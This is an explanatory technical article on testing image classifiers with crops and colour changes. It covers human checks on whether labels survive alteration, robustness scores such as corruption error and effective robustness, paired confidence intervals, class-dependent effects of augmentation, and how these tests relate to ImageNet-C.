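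Machine labels are riskier in a test because the score would partly measure how often the model agrees with the labelling network, including when that network mislabels a crop. They are better used to find suspicious crops for people to inspect.

### Asking people

Bagherinezhad and colleagues considered it infeasible for people to label individual crops, because there are too many possible crops and too many categories to weigh for each one. That objection applies to training, which generates new crops on every pass through the data. A test uses a fixed set of images, and a random sample is enough to estimate how many labels survive:

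1. At each severity, draw the sample without looking at any model's answers.
2. Show each altered image to several people who haven't seen the original, and ask them to choose its class.
3. Ask separately whether the original label is a correct description of what the altered image shows.
4. Have other people classify the unaltered versions under the same conditions.
5. Publish human accuracy at each severity next to the model's, with the number of raters, the viewing time and the list of classes they could choose from.

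Asking people to choose a class tests whether they can recover the label from the altered image, and the later question tests whether the label is still true. Human accuracy at a given severity is the human ceiling. If the labels survive in 90% of the sampled images, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 200 images and about 2 with 1,000.

Human accuracy on altered images should be compared with accuracy on the originals, because people make mistakes on those too. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people recognised 93.0% of the original images and between 85.5% and 87.4% of partly covered ones, depending on what covered them. They missed 13% to 15% of the covered images, but the covering lowered their accuracy by only 6 to 8 points. Accuracy on unaltered images can be even lower when the images are tiny, and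 *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports 85% human accuracy on clean images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Raters are most likely to disagree about partly visible objects. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) studies models that zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about it. Four annotators judged whether the zoomed image showed the target, without knowing which model had produced it or whether the researchers had replaced it. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on every replacement image, such as a random crop or a black frame, and disagreed only on some of the crops that the models had chosen, in which the target may be only partly visible. If the budget is limited, extra raters are therefore most useful for crops that cut through the object.

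A low ceiling may also reflect the raters or the conditions. Observers in the study by Geirhos and colleagues, for example, saw each image only briefly. Few people can name over a hundred dog breeds from any photograph. Testers can use broader categories, but then they learn only that the broader label survives. A patch of fur may be enough to identify a dog but not a Norwich terrier. According to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), no matched human data exist for more than 16 classes.

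A model's correct answer doesn't prove that the label still fits the image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes images altered so that a model still classified all of them correctly while people's accuracy fell sharply. The gap between the two was about 92 points at its widest. Random crops are not designed to have this effect, but the result rules out using a model's correct answers to certify labels.

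People and models can get equal scores but make different errors. Caglar and colleagues reanalysed the human and network answers from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. For each pair of classes, they measured how far confusion in one direction exceeded confusion in the other. If 10% of bears are labelled as dogs and 2% of dogs as bears, the difference is 0.08. People showed some difference in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%. Among those pairs, the average difference was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks.

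People's errors were spread over many classes, while networks tended to assign many different images to the same few classes. The average accuracy of the main pretrained networks did not differ significantly from that of people. So if a model and a group of people both score 60% at some severity, the tester can't assume that the other 40% of images have lost their labels. Publishing the human answers for each image lets others check which of the model's errors people also make.

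### Minimal recognisable crops

A slightly tighter crop can make an object unrecognisable to people. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They started with an image of the whole object and repeatedly cropped it slightly or lowered its resolution, for as long as at least half of the viewers could name the object. An image is minimal if people can recognise it but can't recognise any of its five slightly reduced versions.

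At this point a very small reduction can make the object unrecognisable to most people. In two examples from Ullman's lecture slides *Minimal Images Class*, recognition rates fall from 93% to 3% and from 88% to 14% in a single step. The recognition gap, which is the difference between the rates before and after the reduction, averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that those models lack.

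Average human accuracy can fall smoothly even if individual images become unrecognisable abruptly. If each image has its own size below which people fail, the human ceiling at a given severity is roughly the share of images still above their limit. A ceiling of 90% for half-area crops may mean that nine images in ten keep their correct label and the tenth loses it, so a severity with a high ceiling may still be unsafe for some images.

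In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested for the same effect in networks. They had three networks classify every possible square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet images, and looked for regions where moving the crop by one pixel, or shrinking it by two pixels, changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. For ResNet, shrinking the crop could change whether the answer was right for almost one region in 50 even when the region's side was 80% of the image's shorter side, and for almost one in 12 when it was 20%. Some of these regions were mostly background, and the networks could sometimes classify them correctly without the object.

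They then showed 40 such pairs of crops to people, and a separate group of 20 saw each version. Human success differed by an average of 14.5 points between the two versions, while the network's confidence in the right class differed by 56 points. In most of these pairs, then, the correct label survived the change, and the network's answer was a real error. The human task was easier, because people chose from 10 broad categories instead of 1,000 classes. The human difference may also be smaller than it looks. If 14.5 is an average of absolute differences, chance variation between groups of 20 could account for up to 13 points.

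Each study had selected its crops using the system that then showed the larger gap. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the search procedure used with people on BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image from small patches of it. They reduced each picture step by step until the network's probability for the correct class fell below one half. On these machine-selected crops from the original study's images, the network's recognition gap was 0.99, compared with 0.14 for machines on crops selected by people.

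Funke and colleagues conclude that people and machines are both sensitive to small changes in minimal crops but depend on different details. The human and machine gaps aren't strictly comparable, because one is a difference between the shares of people who recognise each crop and the other is a difference between one network's probabilities. The comparison still undermines the original argument that machines lack this sensitivity. It also gives testers a reason to randomly select the crops they show people. If they show people only crops on which the model failed, people will look better against the model than they would on a random sample.

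A network can also help to estimate how much evidence remains, if it has trained on crops of the same size. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes on small greyscale images from ten classes. For 3,492 of 5,000 test images, confidence in the right class fell by more than 50 percentage points between two neighbouring sizes. Each network had trained on its own patch size, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain these drops, and the smaller patches had probably lost evidence. However, the count uses each image's largest drop across the 15 steps between sizes, which exaggerates how sudden the loss was. If a network trained on altered images correctly classifies new images altered in the same way, some evidence for the label must remain, although it may be in the background.

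### When colour is evidence

Whether a colour change preserves the label depends on whether colour is part of the evidence for it, and object boxes can't show this. A car recoloured blue is still a car, but a ripe tomato whose hue is rotated from red to green looks unripe. If a test of a ripeness classifier keeps the original label, it penalises a model that correctly changes its answer from "ripe" to "unripe" and rewards one that ignores colour.

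With animals, too, changing the hue can supply evidence for a different label. An American goldfinch turned blue looks more like an indigo bunting, and it is not obvious that "goldfinch" should remain the only accepted answer. Removing colour usually makes the original label harder to recover. Some venomous coral snakes, for example, differ from their harmless mimics mainly in the order of their red, yellow and black bands. The label "coral snake" is still correct for a greyscale photograph of one, but the image may no longer contain enough evidence to rule out a mimic.

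Before running a colour test, the tester should decide for each class whether colour is irrelevant, a useful clue or part of the definition. Where colour is irrelevant, the model's answer should stay the same. Where it is a clue, human accuracy on the altered images shows how much accuracy one can reasonably expect without it. Where it defines the class, the tester should specify a new correct answer or leave the class out. GoogLeNet's large losses on greyscale fruit show that it relied on colour, but only human results on the same pictures could show whether they still contained enough information to identify the fruit.

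People also rely on colour, especially when an image contains little other information. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum cite earlier findings that people recognise colour images well at 32 by 32 pixels and greyscale ones at 64 by 64, four times as many pixels. Their own networks also needed larger patches in greyscale than in colour. A label may survive a small crop or a greyscale conversion alone but not both together, so a test that combines them needs a separate human check.

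### Using human data to soften labels

Instead of declaring each label valid or lost, a developer can lower its confidence as the alteration gets stronger. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, did this for training images. Where they could find studies of human vision, they set the confidence of the label to average human accuracy at that strength. They also tried a simple formula,

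confidence = 1 − φ²(1 − p),

where φ is the strength on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is the accuracy of random guessing. With ten classes and half the picture erased, the label keeps a confidence of 1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or 77.5%.

Softening the labels of randomly cropped training images raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 96.0% but lowered accuracy on a corruption benchmark from 73.4% to 71.9%. When training used TrivialAugment, which applies a variety of operations, confidence levels based on human data brought no significant gain. These results measure what helps training, so they are not evidence for or against the human curves as estimates of label survival.

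Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that the curves give every image and class the same confidence at a given strength. This is a more basic limitation for testing, because an average of 80% could mean that every image has become somewhat ambiguous, or that four in five are clear and the fifth is unrecognisable. Only judgements of individual images can distinguish these cases.

Human data are also lacking for the changes that matter most in a colour test. Siedel and colleagues found suitable studies for rotation, occlusion and contrast, and used the contrast results for brightness too. They found none for changes in saturation, solarization, sharpness or the number of colour levels, and their set of operations did not include hue rotation. One of their schemes filled the gaps with the accuracy of a classifier that had not been trained on these operations. Using that accuracy to check labels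 in a test would be circular, because it would count the classifier's failures on unfamiliar images as lost labels. Anyone who tests saturation or hue will probably have to collect the human answers themselves.

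## Scoring the test and reading the result

The tester first sets aside images whose labels no longer fit after the alteration. Each remaining image has two answers from the model, one for the original and one for the altered version. Common scores summarise these pairs differently, so a model can do well on one score and badly on another.

### One crop test under several scores

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 photographs and then one crop of each. It gets 9,000 of the whole images and 7,200 of the crops right, and it gets both right for 7,000 photographs. It therefore gets only the whole image right for 2,000 photographs, only the crop right for 200, and both wrong for 800.

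| | Crop right | Crop wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image right | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Whole image wrong | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy under shift is the share of altered images that the model gets right, here 72%. Anyone who will use the model on such crops needs this number, but it doesn't show how many of the errors came from the cropping. A model that was right on only 73% of the whole images could also score 72% on the crops.

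The drop is standard accuracy minus accuracy under shift, or 90 − 72 = 18 percentage points. This is a net figure, because cropping made 2,000 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right. If both counts had been 500, the drop would be zero.

Conditional accuracy counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the alteration:

P( f(t(x)) = y | f(x) = y ) = 7,000 / 9,000 = 77.8%.

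Dividing one accuracy by the other gives 80%, which is too high because it includes the 200 corrected answers. Gu and colleagues used conditional accuracy to compare neighbouring video frames. Such frames are equally hard on average, so the drop in accuracy between them is close to zero however often the model's answer changes. Conditional accuracy excludes corrected answers, and it covers a different set of images for each model. A weak model may be right only on large, central objects, which are also the easiest to recognise in a crop. To compare models fairly, the tester can also compute the score on the images that all of them classified correctly before cropping.

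In the example, cropping changes whether the model is right on 2,200 images, or 22%. The prediction flip rate is the share of images on which the answer changes at all, P(f(t(x)) ≠ f(x)). It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, so here it is between 22% and 30%.

The flip rate needs no labels. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, use it in a tool that tests models like CLIP on images from particular fields, such as medicine or driving, where labels are often scarce. For each image, they sample several settings of each alteration and average the results. A model that gives every picture the same answer never flips, so a low flip rate is not necessarily good. A flip from a wrong answer to the right one also counts against the model.

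Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flips along sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens. They compare each frame with the one before it, except for noise, where they compare each frame with the first. This choice can greatly change the result. If a model's answer changes only once, at the fifth of 30 steps, the flip rate between neighbouring frames is 1/30, or 3%. But the answer differs from the first frame's answer in 26 of the 30 later frames, or 87%.

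### Corruption error

An operation that destroys a lot of information produces more errors than a mild one, so a plain average over several operations mostly reflects the hardest. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. If E(s,c) is the model's error rate for operation c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_ref(s,c).

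The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over all operations. The relative form first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images:

relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_ref(s,c) − E_ref(clean)].

In the crop example, the model's error rises from 10% to 28%. Suppose a reference model's error rises from 40% to 60%. For this one operation at one severity, the corruption error is 28/60, or 47%, and the relative corruption error is 18/20, or 90%. The model makes fewer than half as many errors on crops as the reference, but cropping raises its error rate by almost as many percentage points.

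The two forms can therefore show different amounts of progress. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below the 100% of AlexNet, the reference model, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets on the relative form.

Both forms depend on the reference model and how it was trained. A reference trained with random crops makes few errors on crops, which makes every other model look worse. The relative form is also unstable for mild alterations. If the reference loses only half a point of accuracy, a small chance difference can double the score, and if a crop raises the reference's accuracy, the score changes sign. Publishing the raw error rates lets readers recompute either form with another reference.

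### Accounting for standard accuracy

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models to show why accuracy under shift is not enough to judge robustness. The first falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted images, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second. The second is still the better choice for a user who just needs correct answers, because it is more accurate on both sets.

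The drop also depends on standard accuracy, in a way that a straight subtraction can't remove. Effective robustness handles this by comparing a model with others of the same standard accuracy. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x, then

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy).

Researchers usually describe β on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of being right. Take the illustrative baseline

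logit(shifted) = logit(standard) − 1.2.

Subtracting 1.2 from the logit multiplies the odds by e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. A model with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 2.7 to 1, so its expected accuracy is about 73%. The model in the crop example scores 72%, so its effective robustness is about −1 point. For a model with 70% standard accuracy, the same baseline predicts 41%. Two models on the baseline would lose 17 and 29 points, although both have an effective robustness of zero.

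With this baseline, the first model in the imaginary pair has an effective robustness of about +20 points and the second of about +3.

#### Fitting a real baseline

To fit a baseline, the tester measures the standard and shifted accuracy of many ordinary models, converts both to logits and fits a straight line through the points. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet without any measure meant to increase robustness. They estimated the line's uncertainty by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples. A crop or colour test needs its own baseline because, as they warn, other shifts may follow different trends. They also warn that the expected accuracy may depend on factors besides standard accuracy, such as architecture.

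A baseline fitted to a few models is nearly useless. A line through two models fits both exactly, so both have zero effective robustness. With five, one unusual model can tilt the line. Small errors in the baseline also have large effects. If the constant in the example were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the expected accuracy would be 75% and the model would look 3 points worse than expected. With 1.3, it would look 1 point better than expected.

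The tester should also fit the line to models with the same training ranges. If half the models trained on random crops and half on whole images, a single line would run between the two groups, and every crop-trained model would appear robust to cropping. The set should include some models less accurate than the one under test and some more accurate.

Relative robustness is simpler and needs no baseline. It is a model's accuracy on shifted images with some intervention, such as a new augmentation, minus its accuracy on them without it. Taori and colleagues recommend looking for a gain in both effective and relative robustness, because an intervention can lower standard accuracy so much that effective robustness rises even though accuracy on shifted images falls. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points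 of relative robustness.

### Confidence

The scores so far use only the model's top answer. Many applications also use its confidence, for example to pass doubtful images to a person. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the differences:

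calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b. If the model is 90% confident on average before cropping and 85% confident after it, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the calibration error on the crops is at least 13 points. The model has become slightly less sure and much less reliable.

An inaccurate model can still have a low calibration error. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes and assigns 10% confidence to each guess is perfectly calibrated. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of their flip score because models differ in calibration.

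### Separating training from testing

A developer can find out what an augmentation contributes by training the same architecture with and without it, from the same random seeds, and testing each version on unaltered and altered images. The results for random crops might look like this invented example.

| | Whole images | Crops | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without crops | 90% | 72% | 18 |
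| Trained with crops | 91% | 86% | 5 |

Crop training adds 1 point on whole images and 14 on crops, so 13 points of the gain are specific to crops. If that difference is larger than chance could produce, the network has learnt to handle crops.

The gain doesn't show that the network has become robust to anything else, because the crops were new only to the first version. Measuring wider robustness requires a third column, for a transformation that neither version saw in training, such as hue rotation. If both versions score 60% there, crop training had no measurable effect on how well the network handles hue changes. If the crop-trained version scores 66% and the other 60%, some of the benefit has carried over. In Lengyel and colleagues' tests, training with AugMix, which doesn't rotate hue, helped an ordinary flower classifier much less on hue-rotated pictures than on unaltered ones.

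An augmentation can also change which features a network uses, and a crop test alone would not reveal this. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compares four architectures trained with random crops and with centre crops. Random crops increased the networks' tendency to classify objects by texture instead of shape. A third column, for images with the texture removed, could therefore show a loss where the crop column shows a gain.

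Both versions should have the same test preprocessing, training time and amount of tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state whether they trained on the benchmark's operations. They allow ordinary crop augmentation but note that it overlaps with the benchmark's translations. Gu and colleagues left out the colour changes that developers normally use for one family of architectures, so that no model's augmentation changed hue, saturation or brightness.

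#### Splitting the augmentation into parts

Adding training conditions can show which part of an augmentation matters. The random resized crop changes both position and scale, so Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with each change separately and tested them on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Training images | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed centre crop (no augmentation) | 63.5% |
| Centre crop of random size | 67.8% |
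| Fixed-size crop at a random position | 67.9% |
| Image moved by up to 30%, then a fixed centre crop | 69.1% |
| Image moved by up to 30%, then a centre crop of random size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Moving the image by up to 30% produced 86% of the gain from the full random resized crop, and adding size changes hardly helped. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the standard augmentation works mainly by changing position. They tested accuracy only on unaltered images, so the table doesn't show which part would help most on a test with enlarged crops, where models trained with size changes would have an obvious advantage.

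### Severity curves and the choice of crop

Averaging over severities can hide a sharp drop in accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on crops that keep 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the area, and another scores 88%, 86%, 76% and 10%. Both average 65%, but the second is better if the crops in use always keep at least an eighth of the picture. A plot of accuracy against severity shows the difference. Adding the human ceiling to the plot shows whether people also stop recognising the objects at the severity where the second model falls to 10%.

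Random crops also add chance variation to the score. Fixing the random seed makes the test repeatable but doesn't make those crops typical, so the tester should also run it with a few other seeds. With one crop for each of 10,000 images and an accuracy of 72%, the standard deviation between seeds is at most about 0.45 percentage points, but with 500 images it can reach 2 points.

If there are several crops of each image, the tester can report average or worst-case accuracy. Average accuracy is the chance that the model is right on a randomly chosen crop. For worst-case accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the model is right on all of its crops. Taori and colleagues use worst-case scoring for video frames, taking the worst frame among the neighbours of a given one.

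Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a model is right on 72% of crops and the test uses ten crops per image. If the model is always right on some images and always wrong on the others, its worst-case accuracy is also 72%. If every crop has an independent 72% chance of being classified correctly, worst-case accuracy is 0.72¹⁰, or under 4%. Adding crops can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the result can't be interpreted without the number of crops. A single crop that misses the object makes the whole image count as wrong, so the label check matters more here than for average accuracy.

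The average score across crops suits a camera that takes one picture from an unpredictable position. If a system has to be right wherever the camera points, or if somebody may try to fool it by choosing the framing, the worst score is more suitable.

### How large a difference has to be

Each altered image has its own original, so the confidence interval for a drop should use the pairs. Let b be the share of images that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. For N images, the standard error of the drop is

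√[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / N ].

In the crop example, b is 0.20 and c is 0.02. The standard error is 0.43 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 17.2 to 18.8 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.54 points.

Pairing matters more when comparing two models on the same crops. Suppose one scores 72% and the other 73% on 10,000 crops, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the crops. The paired margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the difference is probably real. The unpaired margin is about 1.2 points, so the same difference would look like chance. Taori and colleagues draw a 99.5% interval around each model's accuracy. These intervals suit a chart of many models, but two intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison would find a clear difference.

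Crops of the same photograph are not independent, so a tester who takes ten crops from each of 1,000 photographs should treat the results as 1,000 groups of answers. The usual method is to repeatedly resample whole photographs, each with all its crops, and recompute the score each time.

These intervals describe one trained network. Retraining from another seed gives a network with different errors, so a claim about an augmentation or an architecture needs several training runs. The tester computes the gain for each pair of runs and calculates the interval from the variation between the gains. If five pairs give an average gain of 14 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 14 ± 0.6. Bouchacourt and colleagues found standard errors of about 0.1 points or less for their ResNet-18s, so the gap of more than six points between their best and worst training conditions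 is much larger than the variation between runs.

### Averages that rise while some classes fall

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops. They lowered the smallest allowed crop from 100% to 8% of the picture and trained 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy on ordinary test images rose, but accuracy on academic gowns fell from 62% to 40%, and on barn spiders from 68% to 46%.

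The damage also carried over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new classifier for iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes of living things. Crop augmentation during the original ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%.

These are extreme cases picked from very many classes, so chance has probably exaggerated them. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a fall of 22 points is 11 images. Averaging over 20 networks removes most of the variation between training runs, but not the variation due to which 50 photographs are in the test. By the paired formula, the margin of error for such a fall is at least 11 points. A tester can reduce the exaggeration by using half the images to find the worst-hit classes and the other half to measure their losses.

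Balestriero and colleagues also ran a significance test on each class. For 4.5% of classes, they rejected the hypothesis that cropping helped at the 95% confidence level, and for 2.6% they rejected it at the 99% level. If cropping had no effect on any class, the tests would still reject about 5% and 1%, so the 99% result is better evidence of harm. At the 99% level, the share was 0.7% for a small vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. The harm may therefore be much smaller for some architectures than for ResNet-50.

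They then ran a crop test on six pretrained networks. On average, accuracy began to fall when crops kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes the networks still did well at 8%, while for others accuracy started to fall at around 50%. Balestriero and colleagues attribute these differences to label loss, since all six networks showed the same pattern. But all six were trained on the same dataset, so the pattern could also come from weaknesses they share.

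#### How much of the loss comes from the labels

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues replied that ambiguous labels explain much of the harm. They repeated the experiment with ten networks at each crop setting and scored the answers against both the original labels and a later set that allows several labels per image.

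Each class's loss is its best accuracy at any setting minus its accuracy under the strongest cropping. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. With the newer labels, which allow several per image, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with the newer labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

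The 50 classes that lost the most under the original labels fell by an average of 5 points with those labels, but by only 1 point with the newer ones. This comparison probably understates the remaining harm, because choosing classes by their losses on the original labels favours those with faulty labels, and a different 50 might lose more under the newer labels. Taking the best of ten settings overstates the harm, because it gives nearly every class a small loss by chance alone. The fall from 83 classes to 37 is better evidence that label ambiguity explains a large part of the problem but not all of it.

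Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the largest losses into four types. About 53% were between similar but distinct classes, such as "frying pan" and "wok". Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. When a test accepts several labels per image, a model can answer "mortarboard" for a graduate wearing both the cap and the gown and be marked correct. Answering "academic gown" for a mortarboard alone is still an error, and a model can learn to make it by training on crops that show only the cap but are labelled "academic gown".

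#### Finding the class that causes the loss

When one class loses accuracy, the training images that need changing may belong to another class. A small crop of a car can look like an ordinary picture of a wheel, but it keeps the label "car" in training. The network then learns to classify wheels as cars, and accuracy on wheels falls. A sign of this problem is a rise in false positives for "car", meaning pictures of other things that the network classifies as cars.

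Balestriero and colleagues tried removing crop augmentation from the classes it harmed, but this did not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes fell further, from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then weakened the cropping for the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes rose to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.7%. In a crop test, too, the tester should report false positives for each class as well as accuracy.

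Colour augmentation had similar effects. Colour jitter and RandAugment often increased confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture. This is plausible because a network that learns to ignore colour loses one way of telling such classes apart.

#### A test that needed a second column

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) reports even larger effects on small images. Angelakis and Rass trained ResNet-50s on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, and averaged the accuracy of four networks at each crop strength. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36% of each side. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10%, and was close to zero at 43%.

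They attribute such falls in accuracy to label loss, but a difference in the apparent size of the clothes between training and testing could also explain them. At each strength, all the training crops had the same size, and the test images were whole. With 43% of each side removed, clothes appeared 1.75 times as large in training as in the test. Accuracy near zero is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks must have consistently given coats other labels. Testing the same networks on crops of the training size too would help to separate the explanations. If accuracy on coats recovered, the mismatch in size would be the likelier cause.

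#### Summarising results by class

Ordinary accuracy can stay high even when a model fails on a small class. One driving dataset used by Koddenbrock and colleagues has four classes, with between 156 and 4,660 images each. Getting every image in the smallest class wrong would lower ordinary accuracy by at most about 3 points, but would lower balanced accuracy, the average of the four class accuracies, by up to 25 points.

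*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much the range of class accuracies widens when training includes the augmentation. The range is easy to read, but it depends only on the best and worst classes, so it is very noisy with 50 images per class. It would also miss a 20-point loss in any class that stayed between those two. Listing every class's accuracy in each cell of the train-by-test table, along with the number of images, avoids both problems.

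## How the tests relate to corruption benchmarks

Many published models already have scores on corruption benchmarks. From these scores, a tester can learn something about how a model handles a few colour changes, but hardly anything about how it handles crops.

### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images:

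- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

The benchmark also includes an extra corruption for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. These don't count towards the main score. Because the list is fixed, researchers can't pick the corruptions that suit their own model. Some corruptions still vary at a given severity; for example, each image gets its own pattern of fog.

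The benchmark's brightness, contrast and saturation corruptions partly overlap with colour tests. Its code only brightens images and only lowers their contrast, so a good score is no evidence that a model can handle dark or high-contrast images. The benchmark doesn't include hue rotation or inversion.

The brightness score may also add little information beyond standard accuracy. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images and 55% as many on unaltered ones, but 89% as many on images seen through frosted glass.

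None of the corruptions is a crop. Zoom blur blends a picture with enlarged copies of itself, but the edges of the scene stay in the frame. Pixelation resembles one side effect of cropping, the loss of sharpness when a tester enlarges a low-resolution crop.

The three kinds of change remove different evidence.

| Change | Mainly alters | Mostly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged crop | Content, apparent size and position | Colours, and the shapes of whatever remains |
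| Hue rotation | Colour, and often lightness | Outlines, size, position and surroundings |
| Noise or blur | Fine detail and texture | Framing, large shapes and average colour |

A model that recognises bananas mainly by their yellow colour may do well on blurred images but badly on hue-rotated ones. A model that relies on the whole animal being visible may also cope with noise but fail on crops. A model's rank on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor substitute for running the crop or colour test itself.

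### How shifted copies help with motion blur

Training can improve a benchmark score even if it includes none of the benchmark's operations. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which was not used in training. The networks trained with geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images. Those trained with colour changes did no better than the network trained on clean images.

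This is probably because the augmentation overlaid several altered copies of each picture. Overlaying copies shifted sideways by different amounts creates an effect that resembles motion blur, while overlaying recoloured copies leaves the edges sharp.

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compared how operations change the features in a network's last hidden layer. If f̂(x) is the list of feature values for image x, they describe an operation t by the average change it causes over a sample of images:

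f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ].

The network that supplies the features has only standard training, so it doesn't favour any of the augmentations under study. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d_MSD(p_a, p_c) = min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E_{c∼p_c}[ f(c) ] ‖,

where A is a finite sample of operations drawn from the augmentation scheme p_a, and p_c is the distribution of the corruption. It is the distance from the average corruption to the closest augmentation in the sample.

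Suppose there are only two features, and the average corruption is at (3, 4). An augmentation scheme produces three operations, at (3, 3), (−5, 1) and (2, −4). The closest operation, (3, 3), is 1 unit from the corruption, so the minimal sample distance is 1, even though the average of the three operations, (0, 0), is 5 units away.

Mintun and colleagues chose the minimal sample distance because a network can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. The minimal sample distance also stayed low, while the distance between the averages grew steadily as images with impulse noise became rarer.

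The same pattern appeared with AugMix. Training normally draws about 5 million AugMix operations, but a fixed random set of about 1,000 worked equally well on CIFAR-10-C. Using only the 100 or so operations most similar to the benchmark's corruptions raised accuracy by about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while using only the least similar ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. A transformation that is rare in training can therefore affect a test result about as much as a common one, which is a reason to record low-probability operations in a training recipe.

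### Where the distance predicts errors

Mintun and colleagues tested the measure with nine basic augmentations, five geometric and four that change colour or tone. They used all 512 subsets of the nine as training schemes and compared each scheme's distance from a corruption with the trained network's error on that corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means that the schemes fall in the same order by distance and by error.

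The correlation was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90, partly because solarization inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. Schemes that included solarization were closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur.

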